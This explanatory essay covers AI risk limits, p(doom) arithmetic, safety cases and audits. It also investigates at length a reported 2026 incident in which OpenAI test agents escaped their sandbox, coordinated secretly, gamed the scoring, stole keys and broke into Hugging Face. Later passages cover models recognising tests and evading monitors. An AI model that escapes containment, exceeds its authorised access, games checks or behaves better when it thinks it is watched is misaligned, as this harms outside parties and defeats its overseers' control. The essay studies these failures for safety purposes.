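One alternative is to stop asking for a single number. CSET's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends two measures, belief and plausibility. Belief is how strongly the evidence supports an outcome, and plausibility is how far the evidence leaves it open:

plausibility of doom = 1 − belief that doom will not happen

Suppose 1% of the weight of evidence supports doom and 70% counts against it. The remaining 29% supports neither, so the plausibility of doom is 1% plus 29%, or 30%. A sceptic can correctly cite the 1% and a worried person the 30%, but the 30% matters more for a safety limit because the developer has to rule the danger out.

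### Extinction or catastrophe?

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal (November 2026) criticises the whole debate about p(doom). Its two writers have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic claims, though they say they have no special expertise in AI. They want people to examine how a disaster could actually happen, and to check the assumptions and mathematics behind seemingly precise probabilities. They say that when people do this, new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and the remedies are more ordinary than either side expects.

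They also reject extinction as the standard for safety. A RAND study ruled out extinction through nuclear war because the usable warheads could kill hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of people, but not everyone. An AI system that might start such a war would therefore pass a safety test based only on extinction. They add that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. The alarming incidents involved models in training or testing, and they compare these tests to flights in which pilots push a prototype aircraft to its limits.

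The point about extinction is right, but it doesn't help AI developers much. Although a limit for catastrophes has to be looser than one for extinction, catastrophes can also happen in more ways. The next table applies Russell's average of 80 deaths a year to smaller events.

| Deaths in one event | Limit per year |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 10 million | 1 in 125,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 100 million |

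The first row covers a human-caused epidemic, a danger with a familiar pathway. Based on expert estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, AI that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus would add about 1 in 105 to the yearly risk, 12 times the limit. With strong safeguards, the AI would add only 1 in 1,000, which nearly meets the limit. These estimates are still opinions, but the method gives developers a target they might reach, whereas nobody knows how to show that the chance of extinction is 1 in 100 million.

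The demand for known pathways also has a limit. Before 1979 nobody had described the exact sequence of errors that melted half the core at Three Mile Island, so a regulator who acted only on well-understood sequences would have missed it. People have used chatbots widely for about four years without a catastrophe, but this record is only partly reassuring. By the 3/*n* rule, even if the systems had not changed in that time, it would show only that catastrophes happen less than about 0.75 times a year.

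The best reply to the essay is that developers should have to show that their AI is safe, even though people who doubt the apocalyptic scenarios may well be right. Aircraft manufacturers have to show that a plane is safe whether or not passengers can describe how it will crash.

### From a risk limit to a capability limit

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can tell whether a model meets it. Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds of threshold that companies and governments could use.

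| Threshold | What it measures | Main weakness | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Calculations used in training | Very rough guide to danger | First filter for models that need a closer look |
| Capability | What the model can do | Doesn't say how much harm will follow | Main trigger for safeguards |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Estimates are unreliable | Basis for setting the capability thresholds |

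Companies in many other industries use risk thresholds directly. They estimate the risk of a project, compare it with the threshold, and add safety measures until the estimate is low enough. Koessler and colleagues think AI companies should mostly use risk thresholds indirectly. Someone would set the threshold, and researchers would model how an AI ability could lead to harm. They would then use the model to work out what level of ability, with what safeguards, would bring the risk up to the threshold.

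Here is how that might work for engineered epidemics, with invented numbers. Suppose AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, and fifty people a year would like to start an epidemic, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. The baseline risk is then 0.05% a year. An AI model that can guide a beginner through the laboratory work raises each person's chance to 1 in 10,000 and the total risk to 0.5%, so AI has added 0.45 points, which is over the limit. If safeguards stop nine out of ten of these people from getting the help, the total is about 0.095%, and AI has added less than 0.05 points. The company can therefore make it a rule that any model able to guide a beginner through the work must have safeguards that stop nine out of ten dangerous users.

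This rule is attractive because the company can test both parts of it, but the company can't test the assumption that 50 people a year want to start an epidemic. If the true number were 500, the same safeguards would let AI add 0.45 points, more than four times the limit, and laboratory tests of the model wouldn't reveal the mistake.

This is why Koessler and colleagues would not have companies decide whether to release a model from risk estimates alone. A fixed rule would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They also worry that, unlike a cooling pump, a single AI ability can be useful in thousands of ways, so the limit has to balance harms against benefits, the cost of safeguards and uncertainty about all of these. They suggest that companies treat the estimates as one consideration among several, and give them more weight if they become more reliable.

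Without a stated risk limit, a company can choose its capability thresholds after seeing what its model can do, and persuade itself that the remaining danger is tolerable. A limit makes this harder, and it helps the company spend its safety budget on the largest risks. It also spares the company from committing to particular safeguards too early, since any that keep the risk below the limit will do. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, because the public bears the risk. Russell also wants governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*.

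### What companies and the EU have put in writing

In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Most have since based these thresholds on capabilities, as OpenAI did with its Critical threshold for computer security. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets no limit on how likely such harm can be.

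xAI, Musk's company, has also given numbers for severity. Its framework focuses on requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because "non-trivial" has no probability attached. That may seem pedantic, but one reader could take the word to mean 1% and another 1 in a million, a difference of 10,000 times.

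The same assessment gave twelve companies total scores ranging from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best existing practice on every point would have scored only 52%. The graders took their criteria from industries with a long safety record, so the low scores partly reflect how young the AI industry is. A written framework is also weak evidence of how carefully a company behaves. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded companies on their conduct as well. In December 2025 it gave none of them better than a D for their plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's existence.

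The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under the code, a company divides each systemic risk into tiers defined by what a model can do, and can choose to add estimates of the risk. It must explain which tiers it considers acceptable, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable by those criteria. The EU thus requires companies to have a limit but lets them choose it, whereas aviation regulators set the one-in-a-billion figure themselves.

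Some of this reluctance to use numbers is reasonable. Ziosi and colleagues note that existing risk standards for AI mostly date from before general-purpose systems. They also note that a developer is supposed to begin by defining a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so they have no defined set of misuses to assign probabilities to.

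### Should only added risk count?

Companies also disagree with their critics about which risk to measure. A developer can estimate the total danger in a world that contains its model, or only the danger that the model adds to a baseline. OpenAI's 2025 framework focuses on harms that people could not have caused with the tools available in 2021. The test in Meta's framework of the same year is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

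There is a good argument for limiting the risk a model adds rather than the total risk. If a textbook already explains a technique, a chatbot that refuses to explain it protects nobody and gets in the way of students. A limit on total risk could also lead to absurd results. If the risk of an epidemic were already too high, no company could release any model, even one that lowered that risk.

The weakness is that the baseline can rise. If each new model may add at most 10% to the risk from the models already available, then after twenty models the risk could be 1.1²⁰, or almost seven times, what it was, even if every company obeyed the rule. Competition makes this worse. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them, since Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Every company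 could use its rivals' releases to justify lowering its safeguards in this way.

A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, prevents the drift, but many companies could still each add a little risk. A regulator would therefore also need to divide a total limit among them. If ten companies equally shared Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year, each would get 1 in a billion. Aviation engineers similarly divided the acceptable accident rate among 100 possible failures.

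### When AI could also prevent a catastrophe

Limits on risk can do harm if they block something that saves lives. In 2014 the risk researcher Seth Baum described a "great downside dilemma", in which people must either use a technology that could fail catastrophically or go without its benefits. His examples included artificial general intelligence and stratospheric geoengineering, which could cool the planet but might cause a disaster.

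One of his historical examples is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that it would not. The writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, told her he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculation, denied that anyone had produced such a probability. If Compton did use that limit, it was 300 times higher than Russell's yearly limit, and a few people applied it on behalf of everyone else.

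AI's benefits and risks can be measured in the same unit, the yearly chance of a global catastrophe. Suppose that this chance is 0.5% without AI, and that AI reduces the chance of a catastrophe from other causes to 0.4%. If a catastrophe caused by AI would be equally severe, AI makes the world safer only if it adds less than 0.1 percentage points of risk.

| Risk AI adds per year | Total risk per year | Chance of a catastrophe within a century |
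|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.41% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 76% |

On these assumptions, Russell's limit would be a mistake, because it would forbid an AI system that added a 1-in-a-million risk per year even though the system prevented a thousand times as much risk.

But the break-even point depends heavily on the assumption of equal severity. If the catastrophes AI prevents would each kill 10 million people, and the one it might cause would kill all eight billion, the break-even point falls by a factor of 800, to about 1 in 800,000 a year. That is still more than 100 times looser than Russell's limit. This calculation counts only people alive today, and anyone who also values future generations would set the break-even point lower. The mathematician Gowers (2026) applies the same arithmetic to reducing risk in *How worried should we be about extinction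 risk from AI?* He doesn't know how worried to be, but he notes that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives on average.

Economic growth is harder to weigh against extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines what chance of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how much people value extra income once they are rich. If they value it little, almost no amount of growth justifies a serious risk of death. Medical progress is a stronger argument for accepting risk, because the lives it saves can be compared directly with the lives put at risk.

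The dilemma also leaves out the option of waiting. In the example, waiting five years would give up about 0.5 percentage points of protection. If AI brings a 10% chance of catastrophe, and five more years of safety research would reduce that to 9%, the delay is worth it. It is not worth it if safety research makes little progress in that time, or if less careful developers use the time to catch up.

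Much of the benefit may not require frontier AI. Narrow models already forecast hurricanes, and they are also the best candidates for recognising a landslide or a false missile warning. Screening DNA orders doesn't require a general-purpose model either. General-purpose models seem to have an advantage in forecasting political crises, where the questions are too varied for one database, and in finding software flaws. But defenders need them to find software flaws partly because attackers will have them too, so some of that benefit only offsets a risk that the same kind of model creates.

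A fair calculation should therefore count only the protection that frontier AI adds to what narrow models can provide. If narrow models could provide 0.07 of the 0.1 points of protection, frontier AI would provide the other 0.03, and would be worthwhile only if it added less than 0.03 points of risk. The risk depends on who can use a model as well as on what it can do. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview captured some of the benefit while giving access to far fewer people who might misuse it. Restricting access doesn't reduce the risk of accidents inside the company that builds the model or during its tests.

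## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as an accident investigation

The best-documented accident during a test of frontier AI happened at OpenAI in July 2026. While the company was measuring how well its models could attack software, hundreds of AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The damage was tiny compared with a global catastrophe, but nobody had told the agents to attack a real company.

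OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published a separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and recorded reasoning.

### Ten weeks from the first message to the announcement

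| Date (2026) | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared server | None known |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and use other people's exposed access keys to write to Hugging Face | An internal team notices forbidden messages and internet use at about this time |
| 27 June | An alarm sounds, a day after agents take control of the server | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
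| 5 July | Staff investigate an outage and discover the intrusion | They rebuild the server, and tests restart on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | None known |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its data are affected |
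| 19 July | An alarm sounds about activity inside OpenAI | Staff start to stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the two cases | It informs Hugging Face, then the public |

Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. OpenAI detected nothing for just over eight days, and even then the alarm concerned its own network. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen keys and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

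Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems happened after the alarm on 19 July. The alarm sounded at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and shared stolen keys. About 95% ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

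They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code and obtained keys to databases and the staff messaging system. They also misused accounts or applications belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

The attack did not improve the agents' test scores. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper about the test, which led them to believe the scoring software would also check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and stopped.

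The two investigations reached different conclusions about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's report says they were looking for solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked in order to fool it. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions would remove only the first motive. An agent trying to fool the scorer may still attack anything that seems connected to the scoring.

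Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be true, but Hugging Face still suffered an intrusion.

### Which safeguards were missing and which failed

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Filters against dangerous hacking requests | OpenAI had switched them off to measure the models' full ability |
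| Instructions and review software from its public products | OpenAI did not use them in the test |
| Monitors that read a model's reasoning | They ran on other work, but not on this test |
| Separation between agents | Failed |
| Limits on internet access | Failed |
| Security alarms | Sounded on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| The agents' own restraint | Some refused to take part, but most of those on the board joined in |

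Switching off the filters was reasonable, because a refusal reveals little about what a model can do. But it left containment as nearly the only safeguard, and containment had a common-cause weakness. The agents were supposed to be separate from one another and from the internet, yet they all installed software through the same server, which could reach the internet. Weaknesses in this server undermined both barriers at once, much as the failure of a shared power supply can disable two cooling systems.

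OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff did not stop the test.

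### Training, test design, security and management

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks this taught them to look for unofficial ways to communicate. These conclusions rest on OpenAI's own analysis, because the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

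The test, named ExploitGym, gave the agents a reason to cheat. In each task, an agent has to attack a program through one particular flaw, and some of the flaws can't be used that way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents also had very large computing budgets, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the board. The right response to a broken task would have been to stop and report it, but the test didn't reward that.

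The security failures included previously unknown flaws in the shared server. This partly excuses the failures, but a system for testing skilled hackers should be able to survive one unknown flaw. After the July outage, staff closed the route they had discovered, but agents found others within two days. On 19 July, agents also exploited a flaw that was already public.

The management failures are the hardest to excuse. One team had seen forbidden messages and internet access in late May, and on 27 June responders again linked suspicious activity to a message board. But the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. They treated the outage as a server compromise and approved new tests two days later. The information they needed never reached them from others at OpenAI, just as United's warning about a mountain near Washington never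 reached TWA's pilots.

Stopping the tests on 27 June would have been the easiest way to prevent the break-in two weeks later, but it would not have removed the behaviour the models had already learned.

### Bad engineering or a dangerous system?

The Breakthrough Journal article blames the conditions in which OpenAI ran the agents. OpenAI gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, put them in a poorly secured environment and disabled its standard safeguards. The agents then used methods that human hackers have used for decades, and the article finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. On this reading, better engineering would largely solve the problem.

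OpenAI has some evidence for this. In a later experiment, giving a model ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software made it over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym.

Other evidence suggests the hazard goes beyond this test. In May, agents left messages and looked for ways onto the internet while doing ordinary training tasks, such as completing a spreadsheet and finding a file about proteins. Those tasks were also impossible without files the agents couldn't reach, but nobody had asked them to hack anything. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the July attack, and over 90% of them joined the attack. Agents often recognised that it was outside their task, or even unethical, and took part anyway. The investigators add that people have reported other companies' agents improvising message boards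 too.

The Breakthrough writers' comparison with test flights also fits this case badly. Test pilots fly where a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone else, but this test damaged a company that had not agreed to take part.

To help decide between the two explanations, researchers could give the same model solvable and impossible tasks, with and without safeguards, changing one condition at a time. If the misbehaviour almost disappeared once agents had solvable tasks or permission to stop, the test design would be the main cause. If it returned in ordinary work, in other companies' models or after OpenAI had retrained its own, that would point to a hazard in how developers now build these systems.

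Outside investigators could not run such experiments on the research model because OpenAI had locked it away. This was sensible for security, but it kept them from examining the most important physical evidence.

Even a 100-fold improvement might not be enough. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one of every 50 difficult tests, and safeguards reduce this to one in 5,000. A company running a million equally difficult tasks a day would still have 200 cases daily. Most everyday tasks are easier, so the real number would probably be lower, but even rare misbehaviour can't be ignored in a widely used system. The evidence so far fits a real hazard that bad engineering made much worse.

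### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI disabled the test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model five days later. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

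It also now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alarms unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff had applied this rule to the alarm on 19 July, they would have stopped the tests by about 12:35, two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company did not announce this until 23 October.

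During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found new flaws, escaped and reached the internet, and the company fixed the flaws before resuming. OpenAI says none of the escape routes it found was both easy to use and undetectable by its monitoring, which leaves open whether a difficult route remains.

METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

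OpenAI also cancelled the release of a new model, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Reuters identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, and reported that in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Safety testing should work this way, with the company holding back a model before customers can use it. But OpenAI itself decided when to pause, when to restart and which model to withhold.

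### What an outside investigator could have changed

The time between an event and its disclosure varied widely.

| Event | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First known message between agents, 12 May | OpenAI's conference talk, 5 August | 85 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | 5 days |
| The same break-in | OpenAI's admission, 21 July | 10 days |
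| Training resumes, 1 October | OpenAI's announcement, 23 October | 22 days |

OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in within a day of discovering it. The long delay was in disclosing the earlier warning signs, which caused little visible harm but would have been the most useful for prevention.

If a law had required companies to report any unauthorised internet access within three days, OpenAI would have had to report the events of 26 May about six weeks before the break-in. A regulator could then have asked why agents were using Hugging Face accounts and whether the company had contained them. But the law would have to name specific events. If it had covered only "serious" incidents, the on-call staff of 27 June would probably have seen nothing to report.

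An outside body could also have compared reports from different companies. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, it found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in the evidence. If it had found the name by 16 July and told such a body, OpenAI might have learned of its role before agents attacked OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. The attack on Hugging Face was already over by then, so OpenAI would have benefited most.

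A permanent investigation body, like the one that investigates air accidents in the United States, would have had more freedom than METR and Redwood did. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators accepted no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their investigation did not cover safeguards, security damage, OpenAI's response or its planned repairs.

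They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. It was one of the models in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A permanent body could develop its own tools and spend months on a case. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether a developer's fixes would work.

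Such a body would have drawbacks. Wijk and colleagues admit they considered whether harsh criticism might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though they stand by their conclusions. A body with legal powers would not need an invitation, but it would still depend on staff speaking openly. It could help to protect staff the way pilots are protected when they report their own mistakes, as long as this did not excuse companies that ignored repeated warnings.

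### Why a count of incidents is not an accident rate

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company was still searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, and that it said Hugging Face remained the worst case it had found. The number of organisations notified may well grow as the search continues, even if no agent misbehaves again.

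An accident rate needs a measure of use as well as a count:

accident rate = number of accidents ÷ amount of use

Airlines measure accidents per flight. Accidents involving AI agents could similarly be measured per task or per hour of work. The example below uses invented numbers.

| | Incidents | Agent tasks | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 10 million | 10 |
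| Second year | 200 | 100 million | 2 |

The number of incidents doubled, but each task became five times safer. Someone who saw only the count would think tasks had become more dangerous. The public would still have reason to worry about the total, since 200 incidents do more harm than 100 of the same severity.

Even for the July test, outsiders can't calculate a precise rate, because OpenAI withheld some of the quantities. Wijk and colleagues say the company launched "tens of thousands" of agents. The 700 attackers were 3.5% of the total if there were 20,000 agents, and 0.8% if there were 90,000. The attack could also count as 700 incidents or as one, because the agents influenced each other.

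A useful rate would also separate tests without safeguards from ordinary use, just as test flights are a poor guide to the risk for airline passengers. It would need categories of severity, so that an agent opening a forbidden web page does not count the same as one stealing passwords. Companies could publish the number of incidents in each category alongside the hours their agents spent with access to the internet or other tools. An auditor could estimate how many incidents a company misses by adding staged escapes to its records and counting how many the company finds.

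## Safety cases, audits and licences for frontier AI

An accident rate can only describe systems that people have already used. Before a company trains or releases a new model, it can write a safety case, which is an argument for why the model will be safe. Outsiders can audit the safety case, and a government can require a licence, which officials grant only once they accept the evidence. Airliners and nuclear plants need such permission, but frontier AI mostly does not, although companies and politicians proposed many new rules in the autumn of 2026.

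### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. British regulations of 1992 require a safety case for each offshore oil platform. They followed a 1988 disaster on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people.

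A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a lift will not drop its passengers. Sub-claims break this into parts that someone can check: the cables can hold the cabin, and a brake will catch it if they break. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as a load test, and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. The case also lists its assumptions, such as a maximum of eight passengers, and the findings that would require its withdrawal. If an inspector finds a frayed cable, the lift stops until someone repairs the cable and revises the case.

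The argument itself can be wrong, and for very rare harms this is often the larger risk:

P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. If there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the reasoning, and a 1% chance of disaster in that case, the total is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. Looking for flaws in the argument would do more to reduce this total than extra safeguards that lower only the calculated risk, which would hardly change it.

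### A safety case for a training run

On 29 September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The table sketches how the guidelines could fit into a safety case that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company.

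| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Withdraw the case if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward misbehaviour | People and AI agents have removed tasks that invite cheating | Reviewers recognise the ways to cheat | Cheating earns an agent a high reward |
| Agents cannot leave the test environment | Earlier versions of the model tried to escape and failed | The finished model is not much better at hacking | An agent reaches the internet |
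| Monitoring stops misbehaviour in time | Monitors caught nearly all planted cases, and an alarm pauses the run automatically | The model's written reasoning reveals its plans | Monitors miss too many planted cases, or the model recognises too many tests |

The assumption about written reasoning could easily fail. If the software that grades an agent's work could also read its reasoning, training might reward the agent for leaving out evidence of misconduct. OpenAI therefore wants to hide the reasoning from automated graders. It also wants to keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

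A written safety case with clear conditions for withdrawal might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May, about six weeks earlier, and that would have been enough to require withdrawing the case. Staff would still have needed the authority to stop the run and the willingness to do so.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's own staff carry out the reviews, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them.

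### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and his co-authors, who research safety engineering at the University of York, think most safety cases for frontier AI borrow the term but leave out much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI researchers usually plan to write the case for a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through decisions throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. For AI, such decisions might include changing the training data to limit what a model learns about biological weapons.

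The York engineers also object to writing separate safety cases for separate stages, since a choice early in training can create a danger that appears only once the system is in use. OpenAI's September guidelines apply during training, which partly addresses the complaint about timing, but they cover only reinforcement learning, so this second objection still applies.

Another problem is deciding which harms count. One influential proposal covers only disasters that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage is that large. Other industries keep a log of hazards and assign someone to deal with each one. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May would have belonged in such a log, even though they had harmed nobody.

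A safety case can also turn into what engineers call paper safety, a document that justifies a decision people have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards open.

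Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, is sceptical of safety cases for AI and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the start of development until the system goes out of use. That is the ideal, but the Nimrod's safety case fell short of it. A safety case is useful only if someone with no stake in the outcome tries to find flaws in its argument.

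### Models that recognise a test

Test results are worth less if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *r* of real tasks, recognises a share *q* of tests, and always behaves well in those. Testers will then observe

observed rate = r × (1 − q)

A model that recognises 90% of tests would look ten times safer than it is. Recognition also weakens the 3/*n* rule, because only the unrecognised tests provide evidence. If the model recognises a share *q* of the tests, the 95% limit after *n* tests without misbehaviour becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × (1 − *q*)). With 30,000 clean tests, the limit is 1 in 10,000 for a model that never recognises a test, but 1 in 100 for a model that recognises 99% of them.

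This is the worst case, since a model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. But models' ability to recognise tests has already affected research. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, in which a new training method cut the rate of scheming (secretly working against people's intentions) from over 10% to under 1%. The experiment also found that models misbehaved less when they recognised a test, so the improvement in real use may be smaller.

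OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further work. Researchers usually measure this by checking the model's reasoning for remarks about testing, but a model could leave those out. Testers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work, or compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in monitored everyday use.

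### Auditors inside the company

Brundage (2026) writes that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate. His organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer.

In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These could serve as sub-claims in a safety case. If all six work full-time, they will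 have about 500 working days between them, compared with 18 for the investigation of the break-in.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but objects that the evaluators get only the access each project needs, which is less than Altman promised. No law requires the arrangement, so OpenAI could end it.

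### Which rules are binding?

The table compares the rules for frontier AI in December 2026 with American rules for airliners and nuclear plants.

| | Airliners | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | Each catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours | Benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years | None in law; under the EU's voluntary code, companies choose their own criteria |
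| Approval before use | Binding | Binding | None in the EU; voluntary review in the US |
| Outside inspection | Binding, partly delegated to manufacturers | Binding, with inspectors based at each plant | Binding in the EU, where regulators can demand access; voluntary evaluators inside some companies |
| Incident reporting | Binding | Binding | Binding and in force in the EU and California; from January 2027 in New York |
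| Independent investigation | Permanent board | By the regulator | No permanent body |
| Liability or insurance | Compulsory insurance | Compulsory insurance and a shared fund | Ordinary liability law; no compulsory insurance |

The EU's AI Act is the strongest frontier AI law in force. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to have a model withdrawn.

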